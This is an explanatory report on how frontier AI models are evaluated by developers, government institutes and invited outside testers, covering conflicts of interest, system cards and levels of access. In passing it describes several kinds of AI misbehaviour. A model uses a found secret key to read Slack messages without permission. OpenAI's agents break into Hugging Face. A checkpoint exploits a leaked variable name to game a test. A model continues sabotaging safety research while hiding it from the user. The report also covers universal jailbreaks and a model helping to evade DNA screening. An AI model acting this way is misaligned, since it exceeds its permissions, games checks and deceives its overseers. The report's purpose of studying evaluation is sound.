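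Shortly after the tests, Anthropic cut off access to its models for an OpenAI team that had not run the safety tests. It claimed that OpenAI had violated its terms of service, which forbid using Claude to improve competing products. The episode shows that such exchanges are fragile, because the access that lets a competitor find a model's faults also lets it learn from the product. Two competitors might also go easy on each other, since each knows the other will test its model.

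Elon Musk suggested in September 2026 that American and Chinese developers could review each other's models. Curi reports that some people think this is unlikely because the leading companies compete fiercely.

### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, began building its testing team in November 2023. It explained its approach in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published under its earlier name. A government body has no commercial stake in the result and can use sensitive information, unavailable to private testers, about how an attack might work. AISI therefore concentrated on severe risks, such as chemical and biological misuse, and on areas where the state has special expertise.

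Because developers often leave little time before a release, AISI planned to test in tiers. It would start with automated tests, which would take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. If the results were worrying or surprising, staff would spend another week or two trying to elicit the capability by hand. For the most serious cases, experts would carry out full red teaming over several weeks, possibly along with studies of human users. AISI described this plan as its ideal and acknowledged that it did not yet know how often the automated tests would miss problems that slower testing would find.

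AISI also declined to act as a certifier because it considered the science too immature to say confidently that any system is safe. It can inform ministers, the public and the developer, but it cannot approve or block a model.

The limits became clear in April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. AISI had found it the most capable model on individual hacking tasks. It could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours. OpenAI relied on safeguards to keep ordinary users from using these abilities, but in six hours AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a technique that bypasses the safeguards for many kinds of harmful request.

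OpenAI said it had fixed the weakness and its outside red teamers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity hacking jailbreak. But AISI could not properly test that version. In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim argued that the public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the model was safe to release, and that no developer should make that decision. Hashim accepted that the new safeguards might work, and that OpenAI also monitors requests and bans suspicious accounts.

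AISI's testing of GPT-5.5 was still useful because it exposed a serious fault and OpenAI responded. But the evidence that the repair worked came from OpenAI and testers it had organised. A second round of testing by AISI might have settled whether the repair worked, but OpenAI had no duty to wait for one.

American government testing is voluntary too. Neither the White House's voluntary AI framework nor the September accord gives CAISI the power to stop a release. One White House official told Curi that the companies have the most expertise and should agree among themselves on what they want.

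Government evaluators are not paid by developers, but they are subject to politics. In April 2026, Transformer reported that the Commerce Department had picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct CAISI, then changed its mind while he was already being onboarded. The job reportedly went to Chris Fall, a former director of the Department of Energy's Office of Science.

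### How money and access can bias a result

An evaluator can please a developer without falsifying anything. It can spend a few days less trying to get a model to show a dangerous ability, choose the milder of two accurate descriptions, or leave out a doubtful finding. A reader would struggle to detect any of these, so it matters what the evaluator stands to gain or lose.

Payment is the most obvious source of pressure on assessors. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either in money or by subsidizing their use of its models, though some decline. OpenAI says that payment never depends on the result, which removes the most direct incentive to report favorable findings. But an assessor who hopes for another contract next year still has a reason to avoid displeasing the company.

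Developers also support evaluators less visibly, by letting them use models for free. Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, and long tasks use many tokens. If one attempt at a long programming task costs $50, testing one model once on 200 such tasks, with five attempts at each, costs $50,000. A small group with free access would have to shrink its programme if the developer ended that access.

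METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it acknowledges using "significant free tokens" for its evaluations, research and engineering. Elizabeth Barnes, its chief executive, has written that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and cited free access to models as an example. Several developers provided this access even when METR was not evaluating their models.

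Only the developer can grant access to an unreleased model, however well funded the evaluator is. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has over it. The same objection applies to any evaluator without a legal right of access. Developers have legitimate reasons to be careful about whom they give access to. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys, although the key gave access only to public models.

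Personal ties are harder to measure. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee left to join METR, and that one of the lead outside investigators of a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, is married to Paul Christiano. Christiano recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, though a METR spokesperson said he did so only after the investigation had ended.

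AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well suited to judging its models. Barnes similarly says that METR has to recruit people who might otherwise work for the developers, and compete with the salaries they offer, because the developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model. Excluding everyone with ties to developers would reduce METR's conflicts of interest, but it would also make METR less able to find problems.

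The pressure can also favour alarming results, because they can advertise a model's capabilities. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that developers have used somewhat frightening results to their advantage, since they decide who gets access and what to feature in a system card. Leicht worries that evaluators will come to look like part of a publicity campaign, and that their results will lose political support when governments need to act on them.

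### Attempts to protect independence

Some evaluators refuse money from AI companies. METR is funded by donations and a small contract to advise the European AI Office, and its funders include the UK institute. According to an earlier account by Barnes, METR allowed gifts from individual employees of AI companies if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. This protects METR from the most direct pressure, but not every evaluator can raise that much from donors.

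Disclosing a conflict of interest is easier than removing it. METR promises to disclose any conflict it cannot remove in the report it affects, and Gyges could criticise METR's ties to developers partly because METR had published them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, sets out conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods for outsiders who work inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work there, so readers can discount the findings if the limits were severe. These measures do not stop an evaluator from being too lenient, but they give outsiders a better chance of noticing.

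Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture shows how hard it is to avoid every conflict of interest. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic conceded in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, but said that neither existed yet.

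A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) stated that evaluators should neither hold equity in the company they assess nor depend on it financially. Accenture may well meet that standard, since it is big enough to survive without Anthropic's money. It has fewer of the social ties that critics see in METR, but it has a commercial relationship with Anthropic that METR lacks.

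A pooled fund would make evaluators less financially dependent on the developer they are judging. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, on the grounds that philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support the field. An evaluator could then embarrass one company without losing its own income. But if developers chose the fund's managers, they could still collectively favour lenient evaluators. Evaluators would also need access to the models, which the fund would not provide.

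Another approach is to match the evaluator to the test. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, from the University of Oxford, describes four ways of developing tests: by governments, by governments with contractors, by outside groups with grants, and by AI companies. It gives nine criteria for choosing among them. A test that requires secret knowledge of weapons, for instance, suits a government better than a university.

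### Who is able to evaluate independently

An evaluator with no conflicts of interest may still lack the means to run a test. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish the power to decide what to test, how to score it and what counts as harm (design authority) from control over the computing power, data, funding and model access the test requires (infrastructure authority). They call an evaluation independent only if the evaluators can use their own judgement, publish without undue influence, run and repeat the tests themselves, and continue their work over time.

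They applied this framework to 12 African evaluation projects from late 2022 to the end of 2025. In four, African participants supplied data, labour or some of the design while institutions elsewhere controlled the resources. In five, Africans led the design but did not control the infrastructure needed to run or sustain the tests. In the other three, Africans led the design and had at least some control of the infrastructure, though tight resources limited the projects.

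One of the five, a benchmark called Uhura, shows how the problem connects with conflicts of interest. An African research community designed it and used it to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI supplied free credits, and several co-authors had ties to a model provider.

Only two projects were highly independent. Sunbird AI in Uganda tested speech recognition with a foundation grant, and one of its studies needed only about 20 hours of processor time. A South African team studying sentiment in local languages had no outside funding. It used university hardware and some rented computing, and depended on volunteers to label the data. Lack of hardware is not always the obstacle to independence. A fetal ultrasound study led from Barcelona used scans from hospitals in five African countries and ran the whole analysis on one consumer graphics card, but the African sites had no part in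 designing the evaluation or analysing the results.

Adan and colleagues admit that the link between infrastructure and independence is partly a matter of definition, because they count the ability to run tests as part of independence. They also treat a foundation grant as under the evaluator's control, but credits from a model provider as only partly under it. That is reasonable while the grant lasts, but a foundation can decline to renew it.

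An international network of ten government institutes ran three joint tests in 2024 and 2025. In each, the institutes in charge also ran the models. Kenya's institute labelled and analysed answers in Kiswahili for one test and wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the next, but the published reports do not show it running a model in either. They also do not show Canada's institute running a model in any of the three, so national wealth cannot fully explain this division of work. The reports don't reveal whether either country wanted a larger role.

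The last exercise tested AI agents, and its automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The network had no Indian member. Kenya's staff could read the Kiswahili answers, but the scoring tools belonged to the institutes that led the exercise.

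## What do developers test and publish about their own models?

Developers run most of the evaluations in their system cards themselves. They usually choose which risks to test for, build or borrow tests, try to bring out the model's full ability, run the tests on one or more checkpoints, decide whether to release the model, and write the card.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on September 3, is a good example because it covers every step. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out two days earlier and handles some of the same problems differently.

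### Choosing risks and thresholds

Many frontier developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they will test for and how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to do AI research. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or could do all the engineering without a human.

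These definitions don't specify a test score. OpenAI had to guess what would hold a novice back, and settled on a lack of laboratory skill, especially the practical knowledge that scientists rarely write down. It chose four tests of that skill. For three, it set the threshold at roughly the 80th percentile of expert scores, and for the fourth it used a consensus of experts.

OpenAI had less basis for setting thresholds at the Critical level. For three new tests, including one on predicting how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals, it set thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It calls these thresholds preliminary.

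The frameworks leave developers a lot of room for such choices. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Many thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and most companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, which one of the study's authors had helped to write. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The study graded written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised.

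### Bringing out the model's ability

Astra refuses many questions about dangerous biology, so its raw scores understate its ability to answer them. OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer to get a cautious upper estimate.

| Test for the High level in biology | Questions | Threshold | Raw score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
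| Fixing errors in published lab procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished lab procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The adjustment determines whether Astra exceeds the threshold on the hands-on knowledge test. Its raw score is equivalent to 38 correct answers out of 60, below the threshold of 48, but its adjusted score is equivalent to 54. The method hardly matters in virology. SecureBio, which supplied the questions, ran its own test and excluded refused questions. Astra scored 57.8%, also far above the threshold.

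For the Critical level, OpenAI also tested a helpful-only version of the model, with refusals removed. This version did not always score higher. On a test of predicting how mutations change a human protein, it scored 0.35 and the ordinary model scored 0.40, against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI used the higher score. It also warns that all its results are a lower bound, since someone with better prompts, more time or further training might get better performance from the model.

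Anthropic tested two configurations of the same model. Fable 5.1, the public version, blocks some requests about biology and hacking, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic used Mythos to measure the model's underlying ability and Fable to measure what the public would experience. Unless it notes otherwise, its results come from the final snapshots, not earlier ones from training.

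Running a test on several checkpoints can also reveal faults in the test. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to work out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without knowing that only one would. Some intermediate checkpoints inferred that there was only one from a variable name in the test environment that contained "single_true". OpenAI found the problem by reading transcripts and is retiring the test.

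### What only insiders can test

OpenAI's most distinctive test of Astra used records of 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees' work. OpenAI removed the final turn of each conversation and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each write a new ending. Another AI model imitated the responses of the software tools. An automated monitor then checked the new endings for misbehaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times.

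In one of the flagged cases, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. An outside evaluator could write an artificial task like this, but could not know how often behavior like this occurs in a company's ordinary work.

The simulation was imperfect. OpenAI showed a model a real ending and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. The model picked Astra's simulated ending 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test more often than Sol did. OpenAI adds that its engineers' requests differ from those of its customers, so the results are better evidence of risks inside the company than outside it.

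Insiders can also have unusual advantages when they attack a model. OpenAI's red teamers could read Astra's private reasoning, read the internal rules of its safeguards, and see why an attack had failed. One part of their automated search for jailbreaks used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip.

Developers can also respond quickly to accidents. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI selected extremely difficult hacking tasks and planted an easier target that the models had no permission to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that the test covers two planted services in one kind of task and does not show that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

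### The release decision and the card

Astra passed three of the four tests for High biological ability and none of the four current tests for Critical, so OpenAI treated it as High. This was a precaution, because two of the three tests Astra passed may have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for hacking and below High for self-improvement. These ratings can go out of date quickly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that Astra's successor had reached High for self-improvement only 11 weeks later.

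OpenAI released the model despite the Critical rating, which required stronger safeguards. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the safeguards, and the company's leaders then judged them sufficient. The group worked from an internal Safeguards Report, which the card only summarizes.

The table shows how much of the card consists of measurements and how much a reader has to accept on OpenAI's word.

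| Subject | What OpenAI tested | Examples of reported numbers | What readers must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Laboratory troubleshooting and predictions about proteins and viruses | Scores and thresholds for each test | That the thresholds correspond to real danger |
| Hacking | Benchmarks, and long attacks on real software | 10 of 22 targets in one test; a working browser attack after 29 hours, and 12 more to adapt it to the official release | Which products Astra broke into, and how |
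| AI research | Five kinds of task, including debugging OpenAI's own experiments | 78% on 41 real bugs | That this falls short of High ability |
| Behaviour | Planted temptations, simulated offices and replayed internal work | 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks | That the monitor flagged the right cases |
| Safeguards | Automated and human attempts at jailbreaks | The model alone resisted 91.5% to 98.3% of attacks in a fixed set, depending on the subject | That the safeguards as a whole are sufficient |
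| Training data | Nothing | None | That the data were diverse, and that filtering reduced personal information |

Within a month of the launch, OpenAI had corrected the card's scores for Astra on a set of health questions because of a faulty setup, removed a chart it thought confusing, and added a fuller account of the limits of its alignment tests. It listed these changes in a dated log, so readers can see that the September 3 version contained errors.

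### Grading their own work

The company that sets a threshold also runs the test and decides whether the result counts. When Anthropic tested whether a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 could run influence campaigns, the model scored within the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy and used simulated people as targets. These objections are sensible, but they applied before the model took the test, and a reader can't tell whether Anthropic would have raised them if the score had been reassuring.

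Developers' choice of test material can also make a new model look better than it is. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 97.3% of jailbreak attempts in one category of biology questions, while Sol resisted 5.8%. But OpenAI built the test from attacks designed to defeat its earlier models, so a new model would score better even if it had as many weaknesses of its own. OpenAI acknowledges that the older models' low scores were to be expected. It also generated half of the attacks with a program it had not used in training, so Astra is less likely to have simply learned to recognise them. Astra is probably more resistant than Sol, but by less than the scores suggest.

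Both companies published unfavorable findings about their own models. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but OpenAI warned that the score was probably inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different one it recalled from the same software. OpenAI built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. After recent incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Results from a developer's own tests can be accurate, but outsiders have to rely on the developer to disclose problems like these.

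### Why scores are hard to compare

Changes in method make it hard to tell how much a model has improved. Anthropic, for example, has repeatedly changed how it runs SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the tasks and gave it a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. For Claude 4, it used all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned off the model's reasoning mode. It averaged five runs for Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.6, it turned reasoning on and averaged 25 runs. For Opus 4.7, it went back to five runs and set reasoning to its maximum.

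OpenAI was more consistent, but its test was different because it ran only 477 of the tasks from o3-mini onwards. It averaged four runs for o3-mini, while Google averaged ten for Gemini 3.

Averaging more runs mainly makes a score less noisy, but changing the tasks can shift the score itself. Suppose a model solves 400 of OpenAI's 477 tasks, or 83.9%. Its score on all 500 could be from 80.0% to 84.6%, depending on how many of the missing 23 it solved, and that 4.6-point range may well be larger than the difference between two leading models.

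OpenAI also changed how it reported scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. It used the model's most common answer in 64 attempts for o1 and in eight attempts for o3. By GPT-5 it had apparently dropped the voting and allowed the model to use tools. A footnote warned readers not to compare results with and without tools, but readers who see only the headline score will miss it.

Some of these changes improve the test. In the Astra card, OpenAI replaced the automatic grader for one hacking benchmark because the public version often misjudged the cause of a flaw. Other changes reflect differences between products, since developers train models to work with particular tools. But every change makes new scores no longer directly comparable with earlier ones. Even within the Astra card, Sol's rate of trying to get around a blocked command is 5% in the main text and 7.3% in an appendix that OpenAI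 added 19 days later, after revising the test. OpenAI often reruns its older models on the current version of a test, and advises against comparing scores across cards. Comparisons within one table are therefore more reliable than comparisons between cards.

Comparing models from different companies is even harder. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it reported that the model beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) mentions OpenAI's caveat that Fable's result left out nine tasks that had used a fallback model, so the two scores cover different sets of tasks.

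### What developers leave out

System cards focus more on models' abilities and catastrophic risks than on their everyday effects on society. Researchers who examined 186 release reports from developers and 248 outside sources found that developers' reporting on social impact was sparse and often superficial, and had declined for bias and environmental impact. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance between groups more broadly and rigorously.

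Only the developer, however, can say with authority where its training data came from, who moderated disturbing content and on what terms, what the model cost and what infrastructure it needed. In interviews, developers told the researchers that such disclosures got low priority unless they helped sell the product or the law required them.

Anthropic's September card partly fits this pattern. It has about seven pages on bias and election integrity and 40 on capabilities, and its table of contents has no entry for energy, water or carbon emissions. In a paragraph on crowd workers, Anthropic says it uses only platforms that share its belief in fair pay, but it gives no wages or locations.

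The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford University project, scores developers on whether they disclose particular facts. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from the December 2025 edition, covers o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI earned one point out of 29 on the indicators for data, labour, computing power and environmental impact. It earned that point by naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it.

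The index did not require much precision. A developer could earn the point for energy use by giving a figure rounded to one significant digit or, if another company held the data, by explaining what it didn't know and why. The index measures disclosure, so OpenAI's zeros on labor and energy mean that the public could not get this information from the company, and they are not evidence that it treated workers badly or wasted energy.

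### Do the results support the conclusions?

More seriously, critics argued in 2025 that developers' reports often fail to justify their conclusions about safety, citing several examples. OpenAI judged that o3 was close to the High level in biology but had not reached it. The model scored near the maximum on one of four tests and matched or beat the experts on the others, but OpenAI did not explain why it placed the model below that level. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them to human performance or saying what score would have changed its conclusion.

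The critics also argued that weak elicitation made models look less capable than they were. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.24 on some AI research tasks in Anthropic's tests, although METR had already got 0.51 from an earlier version of Sonnet on the same tasks. The problem was worse in Meta's hacking tests, where the score on one set rose from 5% to 100% when other researchers repeated them with better methods. The model still was not dangerous, but Meta's original tests had not established that.

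The Astra card answers part of this criticism by stating OpenAI's thresholds in biology, explaining where they came from and showing how refusals affect the scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) goes a little further by separating the tests that inform each rating from "additional informational assessments". The weakest step is still inferring danger from a score. Beating most virologists on written questions is evidence that a model could help a novice in a laboratory, but OpenAI says that further studies with people doing laboratory work might change its conclusion.

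Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. OpenAI showed its detailed scenarios for biological attacks to selected outsiders but did not publish them because they might help an attacker. It also withheld the names of the browser and operating system that Astra broke into because their makers might not yet have fixed the flaws. Publishing test questions can also spoil a test. The weeks before a launch are hectic, so a team that loses three runs out of ten to a technical fault may report the other seven rather than delay everyone else.

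These reasons justify keeping attack methods and test questions private, but not leaving out how many runs a developer averaged, which tasks it skipped or what result would have changed its decision, because those details would not help an attacker.

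## What do invited outsiders test before a model is released?

Developers often invite outsiders to examine a model before release, which partly answers the objection that developers grade their own work. Some outsiders run their own tests, while others never use the model and only review how the developer tested it. Developers call both "third-party assessment", so readers need to look at what the outsiders did.

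### Three forms of outside assessment

In November 2025, OpenAI described three forms of outside assessment. One is independent evaluation, in which an outside group uses its own methods to reach its own conclusion about a particular risk. Before releasing GPT-5, for example, OpenAI had outside groups test how well the model could work alone on long tasks, whether it schemed or deceived people, how well it could plan laboratory work and how good it was at hacking.

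SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a 2026 example. SecureBio gave the model four sets of difficult biology questions and three sets of longer tasks, such as rebuilding a published biological AI tool from the paper that described it. Its biologists then explored the model by hand. OpenAI suggested ways to get the model's best performance, but SecureBio chose the methods.

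The second form is the methodology review, in which outsiders recommend changes to the developer's tests and the developer can accept or reject them.

The third form is probing by subject-matter experts. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of experts a helpful-only model and asked them to work through their own biological scenarios from start to finish. The experts scored how much the model would help someone with their expertise and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI no longer counts this as red teaming. Expert probing can show whether a model gives usable step-by-step help or only a summary, but experts can only estimate how much that help would benefit a novice.

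Member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, use outsiders to confirm their results, to test their claims by different methods, or to supply skills and staff they lack, according to the Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). An outsider who supplies skills may only design a test for the developer to use, so this work isn't necessarily a check on the developer.

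Outsiders can confirm a developer's findings in several ways. They can rerun tests, usually those with results that are surprising or close to a threshold. This can reveal scoring errors or show that a small change in wording alters the result, but it requires a nearly identical model and the exact original prompts. They can review the methods and ask, for instance, whether a test of knowledge about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only general microbiology. Or they can examine the developer's whole argument, from its evidence to its decision. The Forum acknowledges that people who only read documents learn how a safeguard should work but may miss how it performs in practice.

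### Producing facts and judging evidence

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, draws a simpler distinction in a post on the forum LessWrong. Some assessors generate facts, such as how often a model completes a hacking task. Others analyse evidence, for example by judging whether a developer's report justifies its claim that a model is safe. Shlegeris classes the capability tests of METR and AISI as fact generation, and METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report as evidence analysis.

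The two jobs need different skills, and Shlegeris doubts that one organisation should always do both. A specialist in breaking into computer systems may have no special insight into whether a company's overall safety argument is sound. Shlegeris also expects that developers will have to report most of the facts that matter in a serious risk assessment, and that outsiders will produce only a small share. If so, the value of outside assessment will depend largely on how well assessors can judge information they did not collect.

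Readers also have to trust a reviewer more than an evaluator. If an evaluator reports that a model solved seven of ten tasks, readers need to believe only that the evaluator ran the test properly and reported the number honestly. They must also trust a reviewer's judgement when the reviewer reports that confidential documents support the developer's conclusion, because they can't see the documents. Shlegeris calls this "evidence-laundering" but doesn't mean it as a criticism, since it may be the only way to tell the public anything about commercially sensitive facts.

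### The gpt-oss review

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 shows why a developer might ask outsiders to review its methods rather than repeat its tests. The model's weights were to be public, so anyone could train it further to remove its refusals or improve its dangerous skills. OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could train the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to reach the High level in biology or hacking. Testing this directly required large training runs and expertise that few organisations outside the major developers have, so OpenAI ran the experiment itself and asked METR and other outsiders to review it.

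The review was narrow. According to METR (2025), OpenAI would consider a recommendation only if it concerned catastrophic risk, improved the tests or the attempts to bring out dangerous abilities, and could be carried out within 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, and OpenAI did not ask it to consider someone with more resources than the attacker in OpenAI's scenario, such as a biology start-up that retrained the model heavily and then published the result.

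OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of its paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from a trial of the method on an older model, o4-mini. After meeting with OpenAI's researchers, METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on OpenAI's three other biology tests but not on this one, so METR thought the ProtocolQA result might determine whether a model counted as High.

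OpenAI then ran the experiment on gpt-oss-120b with some of the changes the reviewers had asked for. It added biology procedures with deliberate errors to the training data, ran extra checks on ProtocolQA, and separated refusals from failures. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reported that even after this training the model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below High. The model might have added slightly to the biological abilities already available from open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss-120b.

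OpenAI reported adopting nine of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR's table adds up to eight. METR says OpenAI explained its reasons for declining the rest, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists only three declined recommendations from all the reviewers. One was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that dropping it would leave a major gap.

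OpenAI only partly answered METR's request for clear criteria for the High level. It first said that it made a "holistic" judgement, and later that it had registered thresholds internally before the tests, but it did not share those thresholds with METR. METR could therefore check whether the experiment was a reasonable attempt to make the model dangerous, but it did not know what result would have led OpenAI to call the model dangerous.

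OpenAI also had to approve METR's account before publication. It asked METR to remove a comparison between the draft and the published paper, saying drafts are confidential. The comparison concerned OpenAI's response to the request for clear criteria, which still did not satisfy METR. METR says it did not change its conclusions.

The review improved the experiment in ways that another independent benchmark probably would not have. It came early enough for OpenAI to change its training data, and it focused on the test most likely to affect the result. But none of the reviewers repeated the final training run, so they could have missed an error in how OpenAI carried it out.

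### Which model, and what else testers can see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* divides access into three parts: the model itself, information about it, and time (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

Test results depend heavily on which version of the model is tested. In one of SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had to design genetic sequences that would get past the screening tools used by companies that make DNA to order. The version intended for release refused. A helpful-only version, which OpenAI calls "railfree", found a way past one commercial screening algorithm in most attempts, although the method was already known and would be inconvenient in practice.

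But testing a helpful-only model can't show how well the safeguards work. After OpenAI released Sol to a limited group of organisations, SecureBio tested the model with its safeguards on. Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refused over 90%. It correctly answered 99% of the safe prompts.

Access to a model's reasoning helps testers see why it behaved as it did. Many models write out private reasoning, known as a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a test in which AISI placed Sol partway through safety research that someone had already begun to sabotage. Sol actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs. In 76% of those cases, it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but did not mention it to the user. Without the traces, AISI might have mistaken some of this for ordinary poor work.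 AISI had full traces for Sol but not for earlier models, so it advised caution in comparing Sol with them.

Internal documents can help outsiders interpret their results. If an evaluator finds that a model is bad at hacking but the developer's staff got it to succeed, the evaluator probably failed to bring out the model's full ability. A developer can share its full results or just tell the evaluator whether the two sets of results conflict. OpenAI has given METR an assurance of the second kind, which is useful, but METR cannot check the comparison.

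Information about safeguards also helps testers attack them. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed AISI the exact wording of its safety policies, the reasoning of the AI model that monitored conversations, and the live decisions of its filters. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. A real attacker would not have had this information, and so would have taken longer. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks AISI reported before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

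The EU's Code of Practice calls for at least 20 business days for most model evaluations, but many evaluators get less. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In September 2026, METR had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 and used only five tasks. With so little time, evaluators mostly have to rely on tests they already have and may be unable to repeat one that goes wrong. However, OpenAI gave four private red-teaming organisations more than a month to test GPT-5.6.

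### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three Access Levels, which describe what a developer gives an evaluator and are separate from the AI Assurance Levels for audits. They count reasoning traces as part of black-box access, although some other writers treat them as gray-box.

| Level | Model | Information | Time | What evaluators can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
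| AL1 | Black-box access to several checkpoints and a helpful-only version, with reasoning traces and the option to turn off filters | The model's standing instructions, topics in its training data, brief statements about internal tests, and how well the safeguards perform | At least 20 business days | Whether there are obvious dangers or weaknesses; basic assurance only |
| AL2 | Also the ability to train the model further, see the probabilities of its outputs and see the filters' decisions | Also detailed descriptions of internal test methods and the settings used in the product | At least 20 business days | A more reliable estimate of what the model can do, and where its safeguards fail |
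| AL3 | Also white-box access to internal activity, and full access to the filters | Also full internal reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | The most accurate estimate of the limits of its abilities, and whether internal records support the developer's reported results |

The step from AL1 to AL2 matters partly because testers at AL1 can miss rare answers by chance. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of choosing a dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question. A tester who asks the question 30 times has about a 40% chance of never seeing that answer (0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.40). At AL2, the tester can see the model's probabilities and read off the 3% directly. Further training can also bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't. At AL3, evaluators can search the model's internal activity for signs that it is hiding an ability.

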